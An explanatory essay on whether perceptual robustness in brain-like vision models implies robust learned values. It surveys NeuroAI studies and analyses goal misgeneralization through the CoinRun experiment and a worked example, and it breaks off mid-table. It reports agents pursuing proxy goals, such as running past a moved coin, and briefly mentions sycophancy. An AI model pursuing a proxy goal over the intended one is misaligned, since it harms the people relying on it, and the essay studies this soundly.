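# Does robust perception in brain-like models tell us anything about the robustness of learned values?

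## The inference and the terms it uses

Some artificial vision systems are modelled on the primate brain's wiring, its way of learning, or its recorded activity. Some of these systems can recognise objects in noisy, blurred or deliberately altered images that ordinary networks fail on. AI safety researchers worry about another kind of reliability, whether a system will keep pursuing the goal its designers intended in situations unlike its training. Both concern behaviour that holds up in unfamiliar conditions, and humans seem fairly good at both, which raises the question of whether success at the first is a reason to expect the second.

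Suppose an owner trains a household robot to clear the table by rewarding it each time a cup ends up in the dishwasher. The owner wants it to take away what people have finished with, but every cup in training is empty, and the robot learns the goal of getting cups into the dishwasher. One morning, steam from a kettle fogs its camera, and someone leaves a full cup of coffee on the table to answer the door. The robot still recognises the cup, which a cheaper vision system would have missed, and carries it off even though the person hasn't finished with it.

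### The terms

A *brain-like model* is an artificial neural network designed to resemble a brain in its architecture, its learning rule or its internal activity. A network whose first layer imitates the filters of primary visual cortex (V1, the first stage of vision in the cortex) is brain-like in architecture. A network that adjusts each connection using only signals available at that connection, as real synapses probably must, is brain-like in its learning rule. A network trained on recordings from a monkey until its units respond to pictures much as the monkey's neurons did is brain-like in activity. Researchers call this last resemblance *brain alignment* and measure it by how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity for the same inputs. A model can have any one of these resemblances without the other two, so "brain-like" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies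 which is meant.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system is trained in and those it meets later, as when the robot trains in a bright kitchen and then works in a dim one. *Perceptual robustness* is the ability to keep identifying what is present when the input is corrupted, altered or unfamiliar in style, as with the cup in the fog. *BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) describes a standard test of it, ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to photographs (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each at five levels of severity.

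*Invariance* is a narrower term that means giving the same response to inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter. For example, the robot calls the object a cup whether the handle points left or right. Which differences should matter depends on the task. Whether the cup is full should matter to a system that clears tables but not to one that names objects.

A system's *learned values* are what training has led it to pursue or prefer, as shown by its choices, such as whether the robot takes a full cup or an empty one when offered both. (The "value function" of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward, is instead an estimate of future reward.) *Value robustness* means continuing to pursue the intended goal under distribution shift, whether or not the system stays competent. A robot meant to remove empty cups has kept that goal if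 it reaches for one and drops it, but not if it skillfully removes a cup of hot coffee. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralization.

Finally, the *value readout* is the part of a system that turns its representation of a situation into a preference or an estimate of worth. In the robot, it is the part that converts "cup on table" into "worth moving". Let φ(x) be the system's representation of an input x, and let V be the readout, so that the system assigns x the worth V(φ(x)). Let x′ be the same scene in fog. If perception is perfectly invariant to fog, then φ(x′) = φ(x), so V(φ(x′)) = V(φ(x)) whether the readout is good or bad.

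### Three versions of the inference

Someone who expects robust values from robust perception could have any of several arguments in mind, and they need different evidence. In the direct version, robust perception itself yields robust values:

1. A brain-like model goes on identifying what is present when its input is corrupted, altered or unfamiliar in style.
2. Its values draw on the same representation that its recognition draws on.
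3. Values that draw on a stable representation will stay as the designers intended under distribution shift.
4. So the model's values are robust.

The inference depends mainly on premise 3, and the small equation above supports only half of that premise. The equation shows that stable input to the readout gives stable output, but we need a further assumption about the readout to conclude that the output is the *intended* one. Also, in many of the shifts that matter for values, the representation ought to change, as when seeing a full cup after a thousand empty ones.

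An experimenter could support the direct version by training agents that differ only in perceptual robustness, testing them where the intended goal and a stand-in for it require different choices, and finding that the agents with more robust perception choose the intended goal more often. A single agent that sees correctly and pursues the wrong goal would refute the direct version as a universal law. It would not refute the weaker, statistical claim that robust perception makes robust values more likely. Evidence against that claim would have to show no correlation, or a negative one, across many agents.

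In the common-cause version, seeing well does nothing for the goals. It is a symptom of something else:

1. Some property of brains makes their perception robust.
2. The same property makes the values that brains acquire robust.
3. A network that copies the property gets both effects.
4. So robust perception in a brain-like model is a sign that the property is there, and hence a sign of robust values.

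Researchers can't test this version of the inference until someone names the property. The best support would be a feature that they can switch on and off in a network, with both kinds of robustness rising and falling with it. The inference would be weaker if the feature were specific to vision, such as a set of V1 filters that suppress noise. It would also be weaker if networks could reach the same perceptual robustness by unrelated means, such as training on altered images, because robust perception would then be a poor sign of the property. Premise 2 also assumes that human values are robust, which is at least debatable.

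The enabling version asks for much less:

1. Some value failures begin with a perceptual mistake.
2. Robust perception prevents some of those mistakes.
3. So, other things being equal, a system with robust perception will have fewer value failures.

This is hard to deny outright, but some errors are easily mistaken for support. If the robot mistakes a vase for a cup and puts it in the dishwasher, it has misidentified an object while pursuing the same goal as before, so by the definition above its values have not failed. Mistakes during learning support the claim better, because a robot that misperceives what its owner is praising may learn to value the wrong thing and keep valuing it long after its perception improves.

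To measure the effect, researchers could replace a system's own perception of each scene with a correct description, first in training and then in use, and count the failures that disappear. If few do, the enabling version is true but unimportant. "Other things being equal" can also fail, because sharper perception makes a system with the wrong goal better at reaching it. For example, the robot with the cheaper camera would have missed the cup and left the coffee alone.

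### What the NeuroAI roadmap claims

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) surveys what NeuroAI, the field that combines neuroscience and AI research, might do for safety. It starts from humans, the only known agents with general intelligence, who can perform well in conditions far from past experience, explore safely, understand what a speaker means and cooperate. Mineault and colleagues attribute all of these abilities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. A quick reader might assume from this list that coping with the unfamiliar and cooperating with others come together, and so accept the direct version of the inference.

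The rest of the roadmap, though, treats the parts of the package separately. It uses a framework from the AI company DeepMind, where, according to the announcement *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini sorted technical safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. As Mineault and colleagues adapt it, robustness is about responding safely to unexpected inputs, specification is about what the system should do, or getting it to "do what we mean, not what we say", and assurance is about verifying that it works as intended. The fogged camera is a robustness problem and the lost coffee is a specification problem.

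They then sort the research proposals under these headings. Reverse-engineering the brain's sensory systems goes under robustness alone. Inferring the brain's loss and reward functions, the quantities its learning lowers or raises, goes under specification. Only fine-tuning AI systems on brain data goes under both. This means continuing their training with neural recordings as an extra signal, so that their representations become more like human ones.

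The headings overlap somewhat. Mineault and colleagues put the prevention of *shortcuts*, features that predict the right answer in training but fail elsewhere, under specification, yet they also list shortcuts among the faults of artificial sensory systems. A network that recognises cows by the pasture behind them makes much the same kind of mistake as a robot that values cups in the dishwasher. This similarity is a reasonable starting point for connecting the two sorts of robustness, but the same remedy may not work for both mistakes.

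The roadmap's clearest link from perception to goals is that human-like perception could help an AI system interpret instructions. The roadmap argues that current systems sense the world differently from people and may therefore misread human-written instructions in unfamiliar situations. An agent that could simulate how a person would perceive a scene would be less likely to do so. The roadmap calls good models of human sensory systems "a stepping stone" towards safe interaction. That seems about right, since its own examples of what AI systems lack are an understanding of causality, context and social norms, and a model of the visual system would supply little of that.

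They do not assert the direct version. They point out that humans wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and humans do this despite having excellent eyesight. Their plan is to copy selected properties of the brain, and it lists the robustness of perception separately from the capacity for cooperation and theory of mind (working out what others think and want). If robust perception brought these social abilities with it, nobody would need to study them separately.

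The common-cause version is closer to what the authors do say. They hope that correctly inferring the brain's loss and reward functions might produce agents with human-aligned goals and also representations that generalise well to unfamiliar inputs. But the plan covers several functions, some that shape sensory representations and others that supply reward, and the two benefits may well come from different ones. Anthony Zador's chapter on an "evolutionary curriculum" is closer to the common-cause version. He proposes training agents through stages that mirror evolution, from basic sensorimotor control up to social cognition. He expects this one process to produce both sturdier generalisation and systems that people can align more naturally, much as they domesticated animals. The shared cause in his proposal, which has no results yet, is training history, a fourth way of resembling a brain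 besides architecture, learning rule and activity.

Several of the roadmap's findings bear on how far brain-like *activity* could support the inference. Mineault and colleagues cite work on two language networks, one trained to predict the next word and the other to translate German into English, whose representations predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. So a good match to brain activity does not show which objective a network was trained on, and can hardly show what a system would pursue. They also report null results from an attempt to fine-tune language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions, and suggest that the data may have been too scarce. Even for perception, they see a "rather narrow" direct path from neural data to robust networks, and they ask for a theory of when and why brain-inspired methods make systems safer.

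An older argument from brains to values does not rely on perception. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) proposed using neuropsychology to form a first guess at human values, which an AI system would then refine by observing people's choices. With a better first guess, the system should need fewer examples and so do less harm while it learns. They describe human values roughly as a combination of mammalian values, human cognition and several millennia of social and cultural evolution.

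### Whether later authors go further

The NeuroAI statements of 2025 and 2026 expect safer systems mostly for reasons other than robust recognition. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) raise the robustness of architectures in a chapter on learning, and strategies for alignment in a chapter on language. They look to the body as the source of an agent's rewards, and suggest that an agent that explores a complex environment and changes with it would acquire "appropriate meaningful rewards and punishments". An April text with the same main title, *NeuroAI and Beyond: Bridging Between Advances in Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), discusses safety in terms of liability, the manipulation of users and the difficulty of certifying systems that keep learning.

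*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) suggests that actions, compositional structure (building complex representations out of reusable parts) and episodic memory could make AI safer. *Position Paper* (2025), an essay on "bounded alignment", argues for brain-like AI because less alien agents would be easier for people to analyse, understand and train. It recommends teaching ethical principles from the start of learning, and describes the roadmap's methods as rather ambitious for the current state of the science.

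The common-cause version has been stated explicitly, but about a related subject. In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) suggest that brain alignment and resistance to sycophancy, the habit of dropping a correct answer when a user objects, may both depend on how faithfully a model encodes visual evidence. Their suggestion is about whether a model keeps its answers about what it sees, which is quite different from whether it keeps its goals. The direct version looks more like a conclusion readers might draw from NeuroAI than a thesis its proponents have defended.

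The vocabulary makes it easy to infer robust values from robust perception. Pogoncheff and Beyeler open their paper by listing robustness, fairness and honesty together as behaviours consistent with human values, and they describe small "well-aligned" models as seeds from which aligned behaviour can spread to larger ones. In their main experiments, a well-aligned model is one that has learned to classify corrupted pictures. They train a second network, using only clean pictures, to organise its representations the way the first one does, and it also gets better at classifying corrupted pictures. A small test with language models on multiple-choice questions gave mixed results. They leave open whether the method would carry over to honesty.

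## What has been shown about brain-like vision models

The direct and common-cause versions both start from a model that resembles a brain and, because of that, sees robustly. The clearest tests of the "because" come from networks that are brain-like in architecture, since an experimenter can attach a brain-like part to an ordinary network and measure what changes. (Researchers have also credited robustness to recurrence, meaning connections that feed activity back to earlier layers, and to biologically plausible learning rules.)

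Most of the tests use pictures altered by either corruptions, such as noise and blur, or adversarial attacks. Corruptions don't depend on the network under test, but adversarial attacks do. The attacker takes a picture x with correct label y and searches for the change δ that maximises the network's error L(x + δ, y), subject to a limit ε on the size of δ. Digital pictures usually store each colour value in 256 levels, so ε = 1/255 lets the attacker move every value by one level, which a person would hardly notice. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can calculate which changes increase the error most.

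### A front end that imitates V1

The best-known design was based on a correlation that Dapello, Marques and colleagues reported in 2020 in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They measured how well each of 30 convolutional networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1. Convolutional networks process pictures by sliding small filters across them. The researchers then attacked the networks with tiny changes to the pictures, in one case a quarter of a level per colour value. Networks that predicted V1 better kept more of their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.85. Three of the 30 had been trained on attacked pictures, which is called adversarial training, and these three matched V1 best. Without them the correlation was 0.73.

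To find out whether V1-likeness does any of the work, they built it in. Their VOneNet replaces the first block of an ordinary network with a model of V1 whose weights stay fixed during training. A picture passes through it in three stages:

1. *Filtering.* Each filter is a Gabor function, a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edge. It responds strongly wherever the picture contains an edge or stripes of similar orientation and width. The standard model has 512 kinds of filter, and it draws their orientations, stripe widths and sizes at random from the distributions that physiologists have measured in monkeys.
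2. *Nonlinearity.* Half of the units imitate V1's simple cells, which keep a positive filter response r and set a negative one to zero. The other half imitate complex cells. These pool two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, in the manner of r₁² + r₂², so their response barely changes when the stripes shift slightly. This is a small invariance put in by hand.
3. *Noise.* A real neuron gives a different number of spikes each time the same picture appears, with a variance about equal to the mean. The model therefore adds random noise to each unit, with variance equal to the unit's activation. The noise stays on both in training and in use.

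A learned layer then compresses the result to the input size of the rest of the network, which is trained on labelled photographs in the usual way.

On a benchmark that averages white-box attacks and common corruptions, VOneNets beat their ordinary counterparts by 18% and the best earlier defences by 3%, while losing little accuracy on clean pictures. The gains were large against attacks and more moderate against noise, blur and digital effects. The earlier defences did well only on the kind of alteration they were designed for, so an improvement on both kinds was unusual. Dapello and colleagues tested the front end's components separately and found that the front end's noise accounted for much of the gain against attacks, but that the noise and filters together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Much of the benefit remained when they switched the noise off only during the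 attack. They concluded that training with noise had led the later, ordinary layers to learn more robust representations.

But the noise makes the attack results harder to trust. White-box attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the error fastest, and a random layer can distort it. The network may then seem robust only because the attack is following a bad gradient. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, could not run AutoAttack, the standard battery of four attacks, on the seven VOne models in their collection. They attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suspect that earlier work overestimated these models' robustness. To guard against this problem, Dapello and colleagues had averaged ten samples of the gradient at every step of the attack. They also showed that stronger attacks eventually reduced accuracy to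 zero, which is some evidence that the gradients were usable. The size of the adversarial gain is therefore uncertain, but none of these studies shows that the gain isn't real.

The evidence is better for corruptions, which don't rely on gradients. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) removed the noise stage and built two versions of the front end. One drew its filter properties from the monkey distributions, and the other drew them uniformly from the same range. On a reduced version of the photograph benchmark, the biological version was 7.85% more accurate on corrupted pictures, in relative terms, than a network with no front end. The uniform version was 8.72% less accurate than the biological one, so it was roughly level with the plain network. The biological version did better on all 15 types of corruption.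 Both versions lost some accuracy on clean pictures.

 

The title claims more than the experiment supports, since outperforming one alternative mix doesn't show that the monkey's mix is necessary. The result does give the common-cause version a candidate property, the proportions of stripe widths and filter sizes in early vision, but that property looks specific to vision.

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, went one stage further back. Their RetinaNet imitates the retina and the relay station between retina and cortex. It adjusts for local brightness, compares the centre of each small region with its surround, and in one channel also divides by local contrast. Their EVNet puts this block in front of the V1 block. They tested all three designs on two older networks, ResNet18 and VGG16,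 with these relative gains in accuracy on corrupted pictures:

| Front end | Gain with ResNet18 | Gain with VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 only (VOneNet) | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina only (RetinaNet) | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Retina and V1 (EVNet) | 18.1% | 20.7% |

EVNets lost little accuracy on clean pictures, keeping 96.0% of the plain network's accuracy with ResNet18 and 96.6% with VGG16. The benefit depends on the network behind the front end, as the V1 row shows. Blur was the corruption on which EVNet did worst with ResNet18 and best with VGG16. Piper and colleagues leave open whether the gains hold for larger pictures.

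### Training on recorded activity

Training can also make a network's activity more brain-like. The usual method minimizes a sum such as (classification error) + λ × (mismatch with neural recordings), where λ sets how much the recordings count. Dapello and colleagues describe an early case in which Li and colleagues (2019) trained a network to classify small greyscale images while making its representations more like those in mouse V1. The network became more resistant to both noise and white-box attacks.

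In 2022, Dapello, Kar and colleagues applied the idea to macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. They reported that making a network more like IT improved its resistance to attacks and its agreement with human behaviour. This result is more relevant than a V1 filter to the inference from perception to values, because IT represents objects and not just edges.

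There may be a limit to how much neural recordings can improve a network's robustness to attacks. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, argue that the representations in adversarially trained networks may be as robust as the corresponding ones in the brain. If so, a network that copied the monkey's neurons perfectly would be little more robust to attacks than one trained adversarially.

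### Robustness without brain data

Adversarial training uses no brain data, yet it can make networks more like V1. In *Brain-like Representational Straightening of Natural Movies in Robust Feedforward Neural Networks*, Toosi and Issa (2023) compared ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Those trained on adversarial images, or on images with random noise, predicted V1 responses better than the others.

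The robust networks also became brain-like in a way that nobody had trained for. As a film plays, a network represents each frame as a point, and the points trace a path. In V1 and in human perception, the corresponding path is straighter than the one the raw pixels trace. The robust networks straightened the path too, even in their later layers. Ordinary networks did not, and a network with a V1-like front end showed at most a brief effect in its earliest layers. On this measure, the robust networks were more brain-like than the network with the V1-like front end, even though they had no built-in biology.

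The training lowered accuracy on clean pictures. A standard ResNet-50 identified 75.4% of clean pictures and 52.3% under a weak attack. One adversarially trained version identified 58.5% and 57.8%, so the attack barely affected it. The three networks trained on random noise identified only 39%, 24% and 11% of clean pictures. A network can evidently match V1 better while recognizing pictures rather poorly.

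Robustness therefore seems able to cause brain-likeness, as well as the reverse. The VOneNet work began with a correlation across 30 networks, which fits either direction. The experiments with V1 front ends do show that adding a brain-like part can cause robustness, because the experimenters changed only that part. But ordinary engineering also produces robust perception, which weakens the common-cause version.

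How brain-like adversarial training makes a network also depends on the comparison used. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque IT and V4, an area midway along the same pathway. Its measure is based on the information in a representation that can be used to classify pictures. The robust networks had become less similar to ordinary networks, but they were no closer to the monkey than ordinary networks were.

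### Similarity to human judgments

Researchers can compare a model with people without recording brain activity. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which a model and people agree about which items are similar, for instance whether a cat is more like a dog than a lorry. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied what a model gains from this agreement, mainly in few-shot learning (learning a new category from a handful of examples).

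Their theory imagines a teacher who can see a new object and a student who can't. The teacher describes the object by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this than to that?", each worth one bit. Let ε be the probability that the student's own representation would give the opposite answer. The lesson then resembles a message over a line that flips a fraction ε of the bits, and each answer carries only

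C(ε) = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information. With perfect agreement (ε = 0), C is 1. At ε = 0.1 it is about 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers. At ε = 0.5 it is zero and the student learns nothing. Beyond that point it rises again, because a student who knows that most answers come out reversed can reverse them back. The theory thus predicts a U-shape, in which high and low alignment both beat the middle.

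Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The models most and least aligned with people learned better from a few examples than those in between. Robustness followed a similar pattern. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that most networks misclassify, the five most aligned models by one measure got 59.9% right, the five least aligned got 30.9%, and the five nearest the average got 10.3%. The most aligned models also did best on sketches and on renditions such as paintings and toys.

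Comparing the extremes makes the relation look stronger than it is. Across all 491 models, these robustness scores have correlations of about 0.11 to 0.24 with a model's squared distance from average alignment, after correcting for ordinary accuracy, so that distance explains at most 6% of the variance. The theory also places the bottom of the U where agreement is no better than chance, while the experiment places it at average alignment, which may be a different point. Other causes are likely too. For example, pre-training on a larger image dataset tends to raise both alignment and few-shot performance.

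Testing one model before and after changing its alignment would avoid much of this problem. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) used this design. It fine-tuned models towards human similarity judgments and compared them on eight few-shot tasks. It reports that moving a model's representations into a human-aligned space can beat methods designed specifically for few-shot learning. This result leaves open whether such alignment also helps models learn what people value.

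Hoak and colleagues looked for a relation between alignment and adversarial robustness across many more measures, scoring 118 models on 106 benchmarks. These compared models with neural recordings or human behaviour, or tested them on engineering tasks with distorted or unfamiliar pictures. They then attacked the models using AutoAttack, at limits of a quarter, a half and one brightness level. Average similarity to neural recordings explained up to 13% of the variance in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the weakest attack and nothing statistically significant at the stronger ones. Performance on engineering tasks explained up to 27%.

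The averages combine very different results. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness under stronger attacks. The best predictors included V1 and V2 responses to textures, and tests using pictures that have, for example, the shape of one object and the surface of another. Hoak and colleagues summarise these as measures of selectivity for texture, which is a little confusing because several of the tests reward classifying by shape. The 118 models are also not fully independent, since nine are numbered versions of one network, ReAlnet. The safest reading is that some kinds of human-likeness go with adversarial robustness and others don't, so a reader can't tell which to expect from the word "aligned" alone.

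### What brain-alignment scores can miss

These comparisons with neural data all assume that a model with a good score is brain-like. The usual score comes from fitting a linear map from the model's activity to the brain's and testing it on new pictures. Such scores have drawn heavy criticism. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024), among other work, shows that different measures rank models inconsistently.

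Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. The leading models included V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of videos; CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text; and VGGT, which learns to recover three-dimensional structure. In many brain regions, the scores didn't distinguish these leading models, although they differ in architecture, training data and objective.

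They then applied a stricter test. Activity in one person's V1 predicts activity in some regions of another person's brain well and in others badly. This pattern is very consistent from person to person, so a model of V1 should reproduce it. No model reproduced it as closely as human brains match each other, and the V-JEPA models, which had the highest scores on the ordinary test, failed for most regions.

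*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) takes the criticism further by comparing trained networks with copies whose weights were still random. In 29 cases, the trained and untrained versions of one architecture predicted activity in early and intermediate visual cortex almost equally well. In 23 of those cases, the two versions differed in how they captured the reproducible parts of the brain's response, by more than a threshold based on differences between people. An untrained network can't recognise anything, so a prediction score it can match is weak evidence of human-like recognition, let alone robust recognition.

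McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-like Local Coding Axes*, directly tested the robustness of models fitted to activity in areas of human cortex that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The models predicted this activity about equally well, but imperceptible changes to a picture could shift their predictions drastically, and much more in some models than in others. Adversarially trained networks were far more stable, with similar prediction scores. McNeal and Ratan Murty acknowledge that nobody knows how these brain areas would respond to the same changes. Still, a high brain-alignment score doesn't guarantee stability. That affects any argument that uses such scores to measure brain-likeness, including the suggested link with sycophancy.

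### Present large models

Brain-inspired front ends have mostly appeared on small or old networks, while conventional vision models have improved a great deal. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four adversarially trained classifiers. The best, Swin-L, has 197 million parameters. It identifies 79.7% of clean pictures, and 62.3% when AutoAttack can change each colour value by up to four levels. The stronger attacks in the main VOneNet tests changed them by one. The models can't be ranked directly because AutoAttack wouldn't run on the VOneNets, but large conventional models clearly don't need a copy of V1 to resist attacks. They don't need one to recognize unfamiliar pictures either. According to Hoak and colleagues, Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that many high-performing networks matched or beat people's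 rapid recognition on most of the picture sets tested.

Better performance doesn't seem to make networks more brain-like, either. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) argues that networks have become worse models of IT as engineers have optimised them for performance. V-JEPA 2's high scores come from a different measure, and most of them disappeared under the stricter test, so they don't clearly contradict this.

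Reznik and colleagues also tested whether their robust classifiers label pictures as people do. For each pair of classifiers, they used an image generator to make pictures on which the two confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion" and the other "container ship", for example. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with individual people on 48.6% to 51.3% of its pictures, while the majority choice of the other participants matched individual people's choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

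The figure near 50% reflects the test's design. When two classifiers give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with any given person, so the average has to be 50%. None of the four models was noticeably more human-like than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so these models are partly human-like but a sizeable gap remains.

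### What the robustness tests measure

To test a network against corruption or attack, an experimenter alters a picture without changing its correct label, for example by adding fog to a photo of a cup, and checks whether the network still gives that label. Tests on sketches and unusual photographs use new pictures instead of altered ones, but they also count how often the network gives the known correct label. Few-shot tests count correct labels after the network has trained on a few examples, and brain comparisons measure how well the network's activity predicts the brain's.

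So the first premise holds in part. Some brain-like components make a network's labels more stable under some changes to the image, usually with slightly lower accuracy on clean images, and methods not modeled on the brain achieve the same thing. In all of these experiments, the right answer is fixed beforehand and the network only has to keep giving it. None of them gives the network a choice between outcomes or measures a goal.

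## Why a correct percept can leave the goal undetermined

Even if a brain-like network labelled every object correctly in any fog, lighting or style, an agent that used it for vision would still have to learn what to do about the objects. Reinforcement-learning agents learn this from reward, and the same rewards can fit several goals. The household robot could have perceived every training scene perfectly and still had no evidence whether its owner wanted it to clear away every cup or only the finished ones. This is the main argument against the direct version.

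### Three ways to miss a coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test agents on unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. The level ends when the character collects the coin, dies by touching an obstacle, or reaches the limit of 1,000 time steps. The agent receives a reward only for collecting the coin.

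An agent could fail to collect the coin because it doesn't see it, for instance when noise covers the screen. Robust perception helps with this. The agent could also see the coin and head for it, but mistime a jump and die, which practice helps prevent. Or it could see the coin, have the skill to reach it, and go somewhere else. This last case is a failure of value robustness, and it can happen even if the agent sees clearly and jumps well.

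Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew a formal line between lacking skill and having the wrong goal. They compare two explanations of τ, the path an agent takes through its environment. In one, the agent pursues some reward function R. In the other, it is a "device" d, a rule that turns observations into actions without aiming at anything. Averaging over the candidate reward functions and the candidate rules gives two probabilities for the path:

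p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is how plausible each candidate was before anyone saw the path. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is larger on average than p_dev(τ). Such an agent does poorly on the intended goal but still behaves as though it has a goal.

They tried the definition on a small grid, using paths they had constructed. A path that went efficiently to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun they inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour.

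This definition doesn't treat perception separately, so an agent that mistakes a coin in an unusual place for background and runs efficiently to the end of the level also counts as misgeneralizing. Langosco and colleagues mention this possibility, writing that an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position. If that were the whole explanation, better perception might fix the problem.

### The CoinRun experiment

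In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and was worth a reward of 10. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. It saw only the pixels on the screen and had no memory of earlier frames. It learned by an actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. Here, the actor and critic were small networks attached to one shared convolutional network, so they worked from the same representation of the screen.

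The agent learned to play the training levels competently. The researchers then moved the coin to a random accessible place in each level. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, still avoiding the enemies and obstacles.

An agent running to the right will touch many coins by accident, so the number it collects is a misleading measure of its goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would run into a coin that it couldn't see, and their trained agents got the coin only a little more often than this. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The replication suggests that this small difference may just come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Nearly all of the 59% is therefore probably luck rather than partial success at the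 intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels in which the coin was in a random place. A share of just 2% made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin in the test, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. The researchers only had to include levels in which running to the end and getting the coin called for different actions; they didn't need to improve the agents' visual systems.

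The researchers ran two further tests on the original agent. In the first, they compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, taken at different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference. In the second, they let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

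The designers had rewarded getting the coin, but the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. The actor and critic shared one visual network but learned different proxies for the coin from the same training, so one representation served two goals.

It is less clear whether the agent recognised the moved coin, because the researchers didn't test this directly. They measured which pixels most affected the critic's output. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, but the coin sometimes mattered too, so some information about it reached the critic, though not necessarily enough to recognise it. The visual network learned from the same rewards as the rest of the agent, and since the coin was always next to the wall during training, the network may never have needed a good representation of coins. A ready-made brain-like visual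 system could supply one, but it is unclear whether that would be enough to give the agent the right goal.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose that perception is perfect and that the agent represents only two features, the coin and the right-hand end of the level. Write the representation as φ = (coin, end). When the coin is present, its feature has strength 1. When the end is present, its feature has strength 2, perhaps because a tall wall takes up more of the screen. The value readout is a weighted sum:

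V = w · φ = w₁ × coin + w₂ × end

In training the two features always appear together, so φ = (1, 2), and the reward is 1. A readout fits the training perfectly if w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. This is one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many readouts satisfy it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, settles on one of them as follows:

1. It starts at w = (0, 0) and reduces the squared error ½(V − 1)².
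2. Each step changes w by −α(V − 1)φ, where α is the step size. Since φ is always (1, 2), each change is a multiple of (1, 2).
3. So w itself is always a multiple of (1, 2), say w = (a, 2a), and V = a + 4a = 5a.
4. Training stops changing w when V = 1, which gives a = 0.2 and w = (0.2, 0.4).

If the coin is moved away from the end, the agent has to choose between a place with only the coin, φ = (1, 0), and a place with only the end, φ = (0, 2). The coin is worth 0.2 and the end is worth 0.8, so the agent goes to the end even though it represents both places perfectly.

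Next, add an error to the representation, such as noise that the visual system fails to remove. If φ changes by Δφ, the value changes by

ΔV = w · (φ + Δφ) − w · φ = w · Δφ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a product of this kind is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|ΔV| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖Δφ‖.

Here ‖w‖ = √(0.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.447. An error of length 0.1 can move either value by at most 0.045, so the coin's value stays at or below 0.245 and the end's stays at or above 0.755. Errors of equal length in the two places would reverse the preference only if each reached about 0.67, which is two-thirds of the coin's full strength. The wrong preference is very stable, and a more robust visual system would make it even more stable.

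The table compares this readout with two others that fit the training equally well.

| Readout w | Value in training | Coin alone | End alone | Largest change from an error of length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), coin only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
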